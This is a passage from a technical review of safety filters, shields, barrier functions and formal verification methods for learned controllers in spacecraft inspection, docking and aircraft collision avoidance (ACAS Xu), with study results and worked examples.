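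If the filter's optimization problem has no solution, the filter returns no command. Dunlap and colleagues therefore let it break any rule except separation, at a very high penalty, so that it always finds a command. This ranking is sensible, but it means the filter strongly favors the other rules without guaranteeing them.

They trained ten policies with the filter and ten without, and tested each on 100 missions in the condition in which it had trained.

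| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time with any rule broken | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time with the separation rule broken | 0.14% | 0% |
| Time above the speed limit near the target | 4.2% | 0.001% |
| Time above the speed limit along one axis | 0% | 0.06–0.08% per axis |
| Velocity change used | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Mission time | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |

Both the filtered and unfiltered policies finished the inspection, but the filtered ones used 46 percent more fuel and took 8 percent longer. They also occasionally broke the per-axis speed limits, while the unfiltered ones never did. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to conflicts between rules and suggest changing the penalties if an operator cares more about one rule than another. A designer should look for such conflicts before flight, because they will force the filter to break a rule when several things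 are going wrong.

### Filtering a burn instead of a continuous thrust

The extra fuel use can be avoided. In *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees*, Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub trained a policy that makes one short burn, drifts for several minutes or longer, and burns again. Before each burn, a shield predicts the drift that would follow. If the craft would come too close to the target, the shield finds the smallest change to the burn that prevents it. The shield also requires each burn to leave the craft on a path that either repeats while staying clear of the target or leads steadily away from it, so that an engine failure after the burn would not cause a collision.

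They flew the same policy on the same 1,000 simulated missions with and without the shield.

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2 | 0 |
| Successful inspections | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Average velocity change | 2.8 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| Average duration | 3.2 orbits | 2.9 orbits |

The shield changed 5.6 percent of the burns, mostly by very little, and the mission used slightly less fuel, which surprised Stephenson and colleagues. Each check took about a second, a hundred times as long as running the policy, but this delay hardly matters when burns are minutes apart. For comparison, they cite an earlier inspection study with continuous thrust and a barrier filter, which used 13 to 26 meters per second of delta-v. That earlier mission finished in about 0.6 orbits, so some of the shielded mission's lower fuel use comes from taking more time.

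A shield also lets an operator change the rule without retraining the policy. In an example flight, the operator had enlarged the keep-out zone, so the same policy kept 100 meters away from the target, although it had trained with a much smaller zone. The shield had to intervene more often.

Stephenson and colleagues say the guarantee covers an infinite time without control. That holds for the ideal equations of relative motion on a circular orbit, but it is sensitive to small errors. If a burn is off by 1 millimeter per second along the orbit, a path that should repeat drifts by about 17 meters per orbit. Their simulator includes air drag and the Earth's flattening, which the shield handles with a safety margin. The shield checks that the craft are at least 20 meters apart at separate instants, which are close enough together that the craft can't come nearer than 10 meters in between. A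 fixed margin can compensate for errors for a few orbits, but not forever. If the engines still work, the next burn can correct the drift.

With several inspectors, the shield has to prevent collisions between every pair of spacecraft. Two inspectors and a target make 3 pairs, and four inspectors and a target make 10. Stephenson and Schaub, in *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics*, put an ellipsoidal keep-out zone around each satellite for each of the others and extend the method to elliptical orbits. The inspectors decide at different times, so a burn that is safe against a neighbor's current path may become unsafe when the neighbor burns. The neighbor's shield therefore has to check its new burn against the first craft's new path, which requires the two to exchange positions and plans reliably. Stephenson and Schaub assume the inspectors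 can communicate freely, which they consider reasonable at short distances.

### Taking the filter away after training

Engineers can use a filter during training as well as in flight. The policy then explores without breaking anything, which matters if it trains on real hardware. But it may learn to depend on the filter. For example, a policy that always commands full thrust performs well as long as the filter does the braking.

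Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to measure this, using two learning algorithms, three tasks (balancing a pendulum, and docking in two and three dimensions) and ten random seeds per setting. After training, they tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. They had previously found that earlier studies often gave the filtered agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings, and that almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared once the team removed these advantages.

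The table shows results for two-dimensional docking with proximal policy optimization. "Formula" means the filter uses a precomputed safe set, and "simulation" means it simulates a backup controller. Agents with a penalty lost a little reward whenever the filter intervened.

| Filter during training | Penalty | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Unsafe steps per flight, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
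| Switching, formula | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switching, formula | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switching, simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switching, simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Barrier, formula | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Barrier, formula | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Barrier, simulation | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Barrier, simulation | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |
| None | For violations | 67–91% | 68–93% | 1 |

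Agents that trained behind a filter usually did not stay safe without it. Agents from the penalized barrier filter still docked in 80 percent of flights without the filter, but they broke the speed limit for about 150 steps on the way. Only the penalized switching filter with a formula produced agents that were about as safe without it as agents that had trained with no filter and were penalized for violations. The penalty worked better in three dimensions. With three of the four filters, the agents later docked 89 to 93 percent of the time on their own, with one to six unsafe steps per flight. With the fourth, they hardly learned to dock.

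Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a switching filter with a formula is best for training, perhaps because it leaves the agent free to explore until the last moment. The last row of the table makes this ranking less certain. Those agents never trained with a filter, so all four groups should have turned out alike, yet their docking rates without a filter ranged from 68 to 93 percent. Differences of 10 or 20 points between filters may therefore be noise, but the drop from 96 to 23 percent is too large to be explained that way.

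Replacing the agent's command with the filter's correction in the training data did worst. With either formula filter, those agents never docked.

The study also includes a filter that enforces the wrong rule. The task counts a craft that comes within 20 meters at more than 0.2 meters per second as a crash. The filter allows up to 0.241 meters per second at that distance, so a craft can obey the filter throughout and still crash by the task's definition.

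The practical advice is to penalize interventions during training and to keep the filter on in flight, since even the best agents averaged about one unsafe step per flight without it.

### Learning the barrier function

Barrier filters have two known weaknesses. They make the smallest correction now, even if a slightly larger one would save fuel later. They can also be too restrictive. Because thrust is limited, engineers shrink the safe set to an inner set in which a safe command provably always exists, and the filter does not protect a craft that starts outside it.

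Wijayatunga and colleagues use reinforcement learning on both. Inside the inner set, a network adjusts $\alpha$ from moment to moment, which changes how early the craft brakes and can waste fuel. In theory, the network still cannot let the craft cross the boundary, because $\alpha$ is multiplied by $h$, which is zero there. The condition at the boundary is therefore $\dot h\ge 0$ whatever the network outputs.

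Outside the inner set, a second network adds a learned term to the barrier function, and the proof no longer applies. If the learned term is positive, the sum can stay above zero while the original safety margin is negative, so the filter could let through a command that breaks the rule. The guarantee in the paper's title therefore covers only the first network.

In tests of the method, the craft had to dock with a rotating target from 100 starting positions while staying within a cone in front of the docking port.

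| Filter | Successful | Median fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed barrier function | 88 | Baseline |
| Learned $\alpha$ | 88 | 11% less |
| Learned $\alpha$ and learned term | 95 | 11% less |

With the learned term, the craft recovered from 7 of the 12 starts that the fixed filter could not handle and failed from the other 5. For a craft already outside the proven set, an unproven attempt may well be better than none, as long as nobody counts it as part of the guarantee. Wijayatunga and colleagues recommend that, in the cases that fail, the craft abort, hold its position and plan again.

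In a second test, a craft inspected a satellite for 48 hours and scored 85 percent higher than with a fixed filter. The comparison is uneven because the learned version could also choose when to burn and add thrust to get better views. It coasted for one to three hours between burns, and a barrier condition that holds during a burn of up to 90 seconds guarantees nothing about the coast that follows unless the filter also checks the drift, as Stephenson and colleagues' shield does.

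### Policies that can only choose safe controllers

*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, September 2026) presents a design for a hovering quadcopter that needs no filter. A set is forward invariant if a craft that starts in it never leaves. The policy chooses from a fixed library of feedback controllers, some more aggressive than others, instead of commanding the motors itself. It can switch controllers at every decision.

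Proving each controller safe on its own would not be enough. Two controllers can each be stable and still throw the craft off course when a policy alternates between them, because each may temporarily increase an error that the other then amplifies. Tsai and colleagues avoid this with one function for the whole library:

$$V(z)=z^{\top}Pz$$

Here $z$ lists 14 tracking errors, such as the differences between the actual and planned position and speed, and $P$ is a fixed matrix that weights them. Every controller in the library must reduce $V$ whenever it reaches a chosen level $\rho$, even while the planned position moves. The craft then stays where $V\le\rho$ whichever controller the policy picks, so an untrained policy that picks at random is as safe as a trained one.

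The level $\rho$ must be high enough to absorb the motion of the planned path and low enough to keep every error within its limit. If the path is too abrupt, no such level exists. The proof also assumes that the quadcopter model is exact and that the motors never reach their limits. A strong gust can violate both assumptions, and Tsai and colleagues rely on simulation for wind, sensor noise and delay.

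"Safe" here means only that the drone stays close to its planned path, which doesn't guarantee that it avoids obstacles. If the proof bounds the position error at half a meter, a planner that keeps the path two meters from every wall would leave at least one and a half meters of clearance. The safety argument then also depends on the planner and its map.

### Does the learning contribute to safety?

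In all these designs, the safety guarantee comes from the filter, and the neural network contributes nothing to it. This is the reason for using a filter, since a proof that depended on what the network had learned would be worth little. Dunlap and colleagues put a conventional controller behind their inspection filter and deliberately drove it toward the limits, and the filter kept it safe for the whole simulation.

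Learning is worthwhile here only if it improves performance on the task, and the evidence that it does is surprisingly thin. With Dunlap and colleagues' filter, the policies inspected nearly all of the target even at the start of training, when they had learned almost nothing, because the filter kept the spacecraft nearby, powered and pointed away from the Sun. Training then mainly reduced fuel use. A fair test would compare the trained network with a well-tuned conventional controller behind the same filter, with the same missions and fuel limits. The study used a conventional controller only to test the filter, so it does not show whether the network is worth using.

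The policy still affects safety when the filter's assumptions fail. If the position estimate is wrong or the thrusters are weak, a policy that keeps well clear of the boundary has a margin for error that is missing from one the filter constantly has to correct. Engineers can measure how much a policy relies on the filter by counting interventions and by testing the policy with the filter off. A rising intervention rate in flight may also be the first sign that the craft has left the conditions the policy was trained for.

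A craft can carry a safety net in case the filter fails. This last layer acts only when the others have failed to prevent a dangerous situation. The speed-control policy that Aziz and Wei trained for shared airspace relies on TCAS or ACAS X in this way. A net helps most if it fails for different reasons than the filter. Suppose the filter fails in one encounter out of 1,000 and the net in one out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100,000 encounters. If every filter failure comes from a wrong satellite-navigation position that the net also uses, both can fail together once in 1,000 encounters, which is no better than having the filter alone.

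## Proving that a finished controller avoids collisions

In verification, unlike with a safety filter, researchers examine the finished network itself and try to prove that its commands keep the craft out of danger. They have developed many of the methods on one set of networks made for ACAS Xu, the ACAS X variant that gives turn instructions to unmanned aircraft.

### Where the ACAS Xu networks come from

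The ACAS Xu networks learned by copying a table of scores, not by trial and error. Engineers computed the table by working backward through a Markov decision process, as they did for the rest of ACAS X. The table was too large for the limited memory of certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the training, which adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the network's scores and the table's. The training penalizes errors much more heavily if they could change which instruction scores best.

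The network copies the table closely but not exactly. Some ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems, VerticalCAS for climbs and descents and HorizontalCAS for turns. Their networks matched the table's instruction 94.9 percent of the time for VerticalCAS and 97.9 percent for HorizontalCAS. A network may therefore not be optimal even if the table is optimal for its model.

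The ACAS Xu set has 45 networks of 300 neurons each, one for each combination of five previous commands and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five commands: "clear of conflict" (do nothing), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the command with the lowest score. The networks copy an early prototype, so their failures are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

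Verification does not depend on how a network got its weights, so the same methods would work on a policy trained by reinforcement learning, provided it is about as small and takes as few inputs.

### Proving a property of one output

One standard property for these networks, $\phi_3$, requires a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This means "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score for any input within certain ranges. The property is open-loop because it concerns the network's output for a set of inputs at one instant. The ranges contain too many inputs to test one by one, so the verifier has to reason about all of them at once.

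Such a proof is possible because each neuron does a simple calculation. It computes a weighted sum $x$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,x)$, a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If we fix which neurons output zero, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. But 300 neurons have up to $2^{300}$ combinations of zero and non-zero outputs, too many to check one by one.

A network with two neurons shows how verifiers avoid trying them all. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, let the output be

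$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

and suppose the property to prove is $y\le 1.5$.

1. The verifier bounds each neuron separately. Each can output at most 1, so $y\le 2$. This is true but too weak, because it assumes that both neurons can reach their maximum for the same input.

2. The verifier splits the input range at zero. If $x$ is positive, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs $x$, so $y\le 1$. The other half works the same way, and the property is proved.

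This method is called branch and bound. Practical tools use tighter bounds that account for some of the relations between neurons, and they split only the pieces they cannot settle. For $\phi_3$, they settle a piece once they prove that one turn command scores below "clear of conflict" throughout it. Meanwhile, they search for a counterexample, a single input that breaks the property.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) presents a way of bounding ReLU neurons. On average, it gave narrower output ranges for the ACAS Xu networks than three established tools did. The researchers used it to prove $\phi_3$ and two other standard properties for every network they apply to.

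### What the tools can do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports this year's results from an annual comparison of verifiers. The ACAS Xu test checks four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. In the original study, single cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and refuting 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, typically needed about two seconds for a proof and a third of a second for a counterexample.

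A refuted case does not necessarily mean the network is faulty, because the competition tests the first four properties on every network, including some they were not intended for. For example, if the aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds, it can be reasonable for a network not to respond to an intruder straight ahead.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, in the main part of the competition. The winner did so once, in a test set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, made no errors in the main part. SobolBox reports a property as proved when it finds no violation among the points it samples. It made no errors on ACAS Xu, but its developer says that these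 results are not sound proofs.

An engineer who relies on such a proof should therefore run at least two independent tools. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is for each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

A new input format also allows properties that compare several runs of a network. One new set of 50 ACAS Xu cases concerns monotonicity, which normally means that an output only rises, or only falls, as an input grows. Four tools found a counterexample in every case. Ladner and colleagues have not yet published a description of the set, so it is unclear whether the networks were supposed to pass.

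### Why a correct command may not prevent a collision

Suppose a drone and another aircraft are 1,800 feet apart and flying straight at each other, each at 1,000 feet per second. The network commands a strong turn, as $\phi_3$ requires. The turn moves the drone about 20 feet sideways in the 0.9 seconds before they meet, so the aircraft collide even though the property holds.

The turn should have come earlier, but $\phi_3$ does not cover earlier inputs. It also allows the network to command a left turn now, a right turn a second later and then another left turn. Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires a closed-loop property, which covers both the network and the motion of the aircraft over time. Each command changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next command, and any error in the analysis carries into the following step.

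### Working backward from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed-loop system is safe across the full range of speeds and angles the networks were trained on. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the drone follows each command instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are harder, so the system should at least be safe under these.

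Their method starts from the collisions and asks how the aircraft could have got there.

1. Divide all states with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation, and no vertical separation, into small cells. In the first attempt, each cell covered 500 feet of position in each direction, 100 feet per second of each speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. Including the previous command and whether the aircraft were in level flight, this made 1,267,200 cells.

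2. Run the motion backward by one second. For a fixed turn command this is a linear calculation, so the set of earlier states is exact.

3. Cover the earlier states with a grid and run the networks on the center of each grid cell. Keep only the grid cells for which a network would have commanded the turn used in step 2.

4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, the collision cell is unreachable. If a path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, there is a complete route from a normal start to a collision.

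The networks only have to run on a finite list of inputs, so the method needs no bounds on neurons and works for a network of any size or design. However, it analyzes a slightly different system that rounds its inputs to the grid before each decision. When Bak and Tran found a collision in the rounded system, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

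The first attempt usually produced a collision in the original system in less than a minute. All four examples below come from the unrounded networks, and some were found after a finer search.

| Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone turned as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone turned into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
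| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft lost vertical separation while 498.5 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | The command switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision |

The second collision is the most serious because the system caused it. The drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system started a long right turn, which brought the two within 254 feet. From the starting positions that Bak and Tran give, flying straight would have kept them about 4,260 feet apart. A system can cause a collision like this and still have a good risk ratio.

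In the third case, the aircraft fell short of the safe distance by only 1.5 feet. This still counts as a failure because a proof needs an exact threshold.

The fourth points to a design error. When the intruder crossed directly behind the drone, the number for its bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider the likely cause to be this jump, which changed one of the network's inputs by the largest possible amount although the situation had hardly changed. An engineer can avoid it by giving the network the intruder's position as two coordinates instead of a distance and an angle.

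Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (590 to 710 knots), which is faster than airliners usually cruise. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. The proof covers every angle and every intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second, but it applies only to drones in this speed range that round their inputs in flight. Bak and Tran suggest that a designer could add this rounding on purpose to make the system easier to verify, though it would perform slightly worse.

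### What random simulation would have missed

The developers originally tested the compressed networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size for level flight and another 100 for encounters in which the aircraft approach each other's altitude. They kept the proof's ideal assumptions and drew speeds and angles evenly from the whole range.

In level flight, a batch had about 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000 encounters. In the other case, a batch averaged 0.07 collisions, or about one in 21 million encounters, so a developer who ran a single batch of that case would have had a 93 percent chance of seeing no collision.

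A developer who used the simulations to set safe speed limits would also have set them wrongly, because the simulations missed collisions at other speeds. In 150 million simulated level encounters, the fastest drone to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward analysis found a level collision at 882. The slowest intruder in those simulated collisions was flying at 928 feet per second, but the analysis found one at 390. With changing altitude, the fastest drone to collide in simulation flew at 343 feet per second, compared with 964 in the analysis.

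The backward analysis does not give a failure rate, however, and a meeting between a 68-knot drone and a 650-knot jet may almost never happen. Estimating that rate requires statistical tests on realistic encounters. An earlier simulation study with sensor errors and maneuvering intruders estimated the chance of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000, but the sensor errors made it impossible to tell whether the networks themselves were at fault.

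### Working forward from first contact

Julian and Kochenderfer had instead used forward reachability on their two simplified systems. This method starts with every state in which an encounter can begin and computes everything that could happen next.

In one study, researchers divided the states into cells and used a verifier to find every instruction the network might give somewhere in each cell. They then assumed that the network could give any of those instructions anywhere in the cell, and marked all the cells the aircraft could reach one second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If neither the final set nor any earlier one contains a collision, the system is safe for all future time.

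The VerticalCAS analysis assumed that the intruder flies level. It used 653,600 cells and took 5.5 hours of processor time. If pilots accelerate exactly as instructed, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The proof still works if the pilot's acceleration is off by up to 5 feet per second squared, but fails at 6. With an error of 5, the minimum vertical separation falls to 101 feet, just above the limit of 100.

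The guarantee also fails if the pilot responds up to three seconds late. The system tells the pilot to descend, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the aircraft has climbed past the intruder, the system tells the pilot to climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee with a rule that prevents the system from reversing its instructions a second time.

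HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, even with the speeds fixed at 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet if the drone turns at exactly the specified rates and the intruder flies straight, but the proof failed when the turn rates varied slightly. After the networks were retrained to issue alerts more readily, the proof held even with turn rates off by 0.2 degrees per second.

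They could not prove safety with position errors of 5 percent of the distance, or with two equally fast aircraft. Neither failure shows that the aircraft would collide, because the method includes some motions that cannot happen. A cell may contain one state that leads to a left turn and another that leads to a right turn, and the analysis allows both turns from both states. A failed forward proof may therefore be a false alarm, whereas Bak and Tran replayed every collision they report.

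The backward method was also faster. At the same two fixed speeds, Bak and Tran used it to prove the rounded version of their larger networks safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two hours of processor time.

### A proof that covers unlimited time

Another approach is to prove that a rule is safe, then check that the network obeys it. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does this using a formal logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Its running example is a car approaching a slower one, which is much like a spacecraft approaching a target head-on.

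Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed, $B$ the strongest braking and $T$ the longest time between two decisions. A simple rule allows an acceleration $a$ toward the car in front if there will still be room to stop at the next decision:

$$p-vT-\tfrac12aT^2>\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}$$

Suppose the gap is 30 meters, the closing speed is 10 meters per second, full braking is 5 meters per second squared, and the controller makes a decision every second. The rule allows an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared because, after one second, the gap would be 19 meters and stopping would take 14.4 meters. It forbids an acceleration of 4 meters per second squared because the gap would be 18 meters and stopping would take 19.6 meters. Full braking is always allowed.

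The proof then has three parts.

1. An engineer proves in the logic that any controller that obeys the rule stays safe. The key is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no allowed command can break. Here the invariant is that the gap exceeds the stopping distance. If every decision preserves it, it holds after any number of decisions, so the proof has no time limit.

2. A program turns the rule into a formula that connects the current state with the network's command.

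3. A verifier checks that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state where the invariant holds.

The last part is an open-loop property, like $\phi_3$, which is a plausible sanity check. But this property comes from a proof about the motion, so a network that satisfies it is safe in the closed loop.

Stopping distances depend on the square of the speed, but fast verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a method that divides the problem into linear pieces without losing exactness. On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others, they listed every region where the network breaks the rule, which helps with retraining the network or deciding where a backup controller should take over.

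The rule can be stricter than necessary, so a network that breaks it will not always cause a collision. The engineer has to find the rule and prove it first, which is easiest for problems that control theorists have already studied. Like the theorem behind barrier filters, the proof relies on an accurate model, including the strength of the brakes.

### When the position estimate is wrong

Most of these proofs assume that the controller knows where both aircraft are. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, drop that assumption. They treat the controller's position estimate as the true state plus an error $e$ of limited size, and let the error take its worst possible value at every moment. For a fixed controller, they compute

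$$V(x,t)=\min_{d,\,e}\;\min_{\tau\in[t,T]} l\big(x(\tau)\big)$$

where $l$ is the distance to the nearest failure state (zero or negative inside the failure region), $d$ stands for disturbances such as wind, and $T$ is the end of the period. If $V$ is positive, no allowed combination of errors and disturbances leads to failure before $T$. The computation runs backward from $T$, as it does for the ACAS X table.

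For a simple controller, this calculation can be exact up to the numerical grid, and it also gives the sequence of errors that would cause a failure. For a neural network, a verifier first bounds the commands the network could give for any estimate within the error limit. The analysis then assumes the worst command within those bounds, so it may reject a safe controller but will not approve an unsafe one.

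Lin and colleagues applied the method to a rover steered by a neural network and to an aircraft that estimates its position on the taxiway from camera images while taxiing at 5 meters per second. They argue that assuming an error limit loses no generality, because an engineer can always set the limit high enough to include every error that will occur. This is mathematically true, but nobody knows how large a camera network's errors will be in unfamiliar light, and a limit that is certain to include them may be too large for the proof to succeed.

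A worst-case proof is unsuitable for satellites avoiding debris, even when the policy is small enough to verify. Ferrara and colleagues' burn-or-wait policy has four inputs and two commands, so it is small enough for any of these methods, but its position errors follow a Gaussian distribution, which has no maximum. In every conjunction, some possible error leads to a collision, whatever the policy does.

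Such problems need a bound on a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes lower and upper bounds on the chance that an input drawn from a given distribution violates an open-loop property. On the ACAS Xu networks, its bounds were mostly tighter than those of an earlier tool, ProbStar, while another method timed out in every case. These bounds still apply only to single commands, not to whole flights. A network that gives a bad command for 1 percent of inputs could affect almost no flights or most of them, depending on how often flights encounter those inputs.

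### Rounding, time steps and dimension

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a flight computer rounds every result. If two commands have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the controller chooses. The same network can give different results on two computers that add numbers in different orders.

The competition had to change its rules because of this. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to lie exactly within the limits. A tool still receives full points if the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, but its counterexample then does not count against a tool that claims a proof. For a flight system, an engineer can instead prove that the right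 command's score beats every other command's score by more than the largest possible rounding error.

A proof that covers only separate moments in time can miss a collision between them. Bak and Tran check the distance between aircraft only once per second, when the system makes a decision. At 2,400 feet per second, the fastest closing speed they allow, two aircraft cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Their proof for fast drones does not rule this out. They say standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

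A simple way to close the gap is to require more distance at each check, as Stephenson and colleagues' shield does. Any moment is at most half a second from a check, and aircraft at the highest closing speed cover 1,200 feet in that time. The proof would therefore have to show a separation of 1,700 feet at every check instead of 500. In HorizontalCAS, aircraft close at 385 feet per second at most, so about 693 feet is enough, which is less than the 1,046 feet that Julian and Kochenderfer already proved.

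The hardest limit is the number of variables. The analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 hours with both speeds fixed. Dividing each speed into ten intervals would multiply the number of cells by 100, and the same calculation would take about 22,700 hours. A docking spacecraft has even more variables, and a network with memory adds one for each number it stores. If a policy outputs continuous thrust, a backward search also can't check the possible commands one by one.

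*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the errors that accumulate over a flight by combining forward and backward analysis. The forward analysis computes where the craft can go from its starting states. The backward analysis computes the states from which the craft might reach danger and the states from which it is certain to reach its goal, even with disturbances. The method has to overestimate the dangerous set and underestimate the goal-reaching set, because leaving out a dangerous state or including one that might miss the goal would make the proof wrong. If the forward and backward sets can meet partway through the flight, each analysis accumulates errors over only part of it.

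Akinwande and colleagues report large improvements over earlier backward reachability methods on their benchmarks, which include systems with nonlinear motion. But the guarantee covers only a fixed number of time steps, and they acknowledge that precise reachability methods scale poorly as variables are added. A certificate is a single function that proves safety if it can be shown to have certain properties. Using one avoids computing reachable sets step by step, but someone has to find a suitable function first.

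## Training a controller together with its proof

A network trained only for reward may not have a certificate. Mandal and colleagues therefore trained the certificate as a second neural network alongside the controller, and kept changing both until a verifier found no faults. They used the two-dimensional docking task with the distance-dependent speed limit, where ordinary training had produced networks that docked reliably but often flew too fast.

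### Three conditions

Docking is a reach-while-avoid task: from every starting state, the craft must eventually reach a goal state without passing through an unsafe one. Let $x$ be the craft's position and velocity, and let $x'$ be its state one step later under the controller. Mandal and colleagues define a certificate as a function $V$ that satisfies three conditions for some $\alpha>\beta$ and $\varepsilon>0$:

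1. In every starting state, $V(x)\le\beta$.
2. In every state outside the goal with $V(x)\le\beta$, the next step lowers the value by at least $\varepsilon$, so $V(x')\le V(x)-\varepsilon$.
3. In every unsafe state, $V(x)\ge\alpha$.

$V$ starts at $\beta$ or below, and each step outside the goal lowers it, so the second condition keeps applying. The craft cannot enter an unsafe state, because $V$ would have to rise to $\alpha$. If $V$ has a lowest value $\psi$, it cannot fall forever, so the craft reaches the goal within $(\beta-\psi)/\varepsilon$ steps.

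For a craft that moves 10 centimeters closer to its target at every step, the distance to the target in meters is a certificate. If the craft starts within 3 meters and everything beyond 4 meters is unsafe, then $\beta=3$, $\alpha=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and the craft arrives within 30 steps. A real spacecraft has momentum and may drift away before its thrusters turn it around, so distance alone is not enough. The certificate has to combine position and velocity, and the right combination is hard to guess for a neural controller.

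A certificate lets the verifier check a single step instead of the whole flight, which would require a linked copy of the controller for every step. Most of the networks in the earlier docking tests took at least 50 steps.

However, the guaranteed arrival time can be very late. Mandal and colleagues set $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$. If the lowest value of $V$ is −10, the upper bound on arrival is 110 million steps, or about three and a half years at one step per second. The craft will normally dock far sooner, but guaranteeing that it docks by a deadline requires a larger $\varepsilon$ or a separate proof.

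### The training loop

The method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

1. Proximal policy optimization trains an initial controller. Mandal and colleagues simplified the original benchmark to make verification easier. They cut each of the two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, switched to ReLU neurons, and started the craft within 5 meters of the target instead of 150. They also rewarded progress in $|x|+|y|$ instead of the straight-line distance, which produced more direct approaches.

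2. A program trains the controller and certificate together on sampled states. This stage uses no reward. It minimizes a loss that measures how badly the samples break the conditions. For the second condition, each sample with $V(x)\le\beta$ contributes
$$\max\big(0,\;10^{-4}+V(x')-V(x)\big)$$
The loss asks for a drop 1,000 times as large as the proof needs, which leaves some margin for states between the samples. Training continues until the loss is zero.

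3. The verifier searches all the covered states, including those between the samples, for one that breaks a condition. For a fixed time step, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust, so the verifier can treat the controller, the motion and the certificate as one large ReLU network.

4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds several nearby points to the training data and goes back to step 2. Adding a neighborhood of points makes it less likely that the networks merely memorize a correction at one point.

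The loop stops when the verifier finds no more counterexamples, or after 12 hours. It may never succeed. If it does, the proof depends only on the verifier and the model of the motion, not on how well the samples covered the state space. Because $\varepsilon$ is so small, a numerical tolerance larger than one ten-millionth in the verifier's arithmetic could hide a violation.

Because the second condition applies only where $V\le\beta$, training can also produce a certificate that satisfies it merely by giving almost every state a value above $\beta$. Only the starting states in the training data push the values down, so the data must contain enough of them.

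### Fixed values and chains

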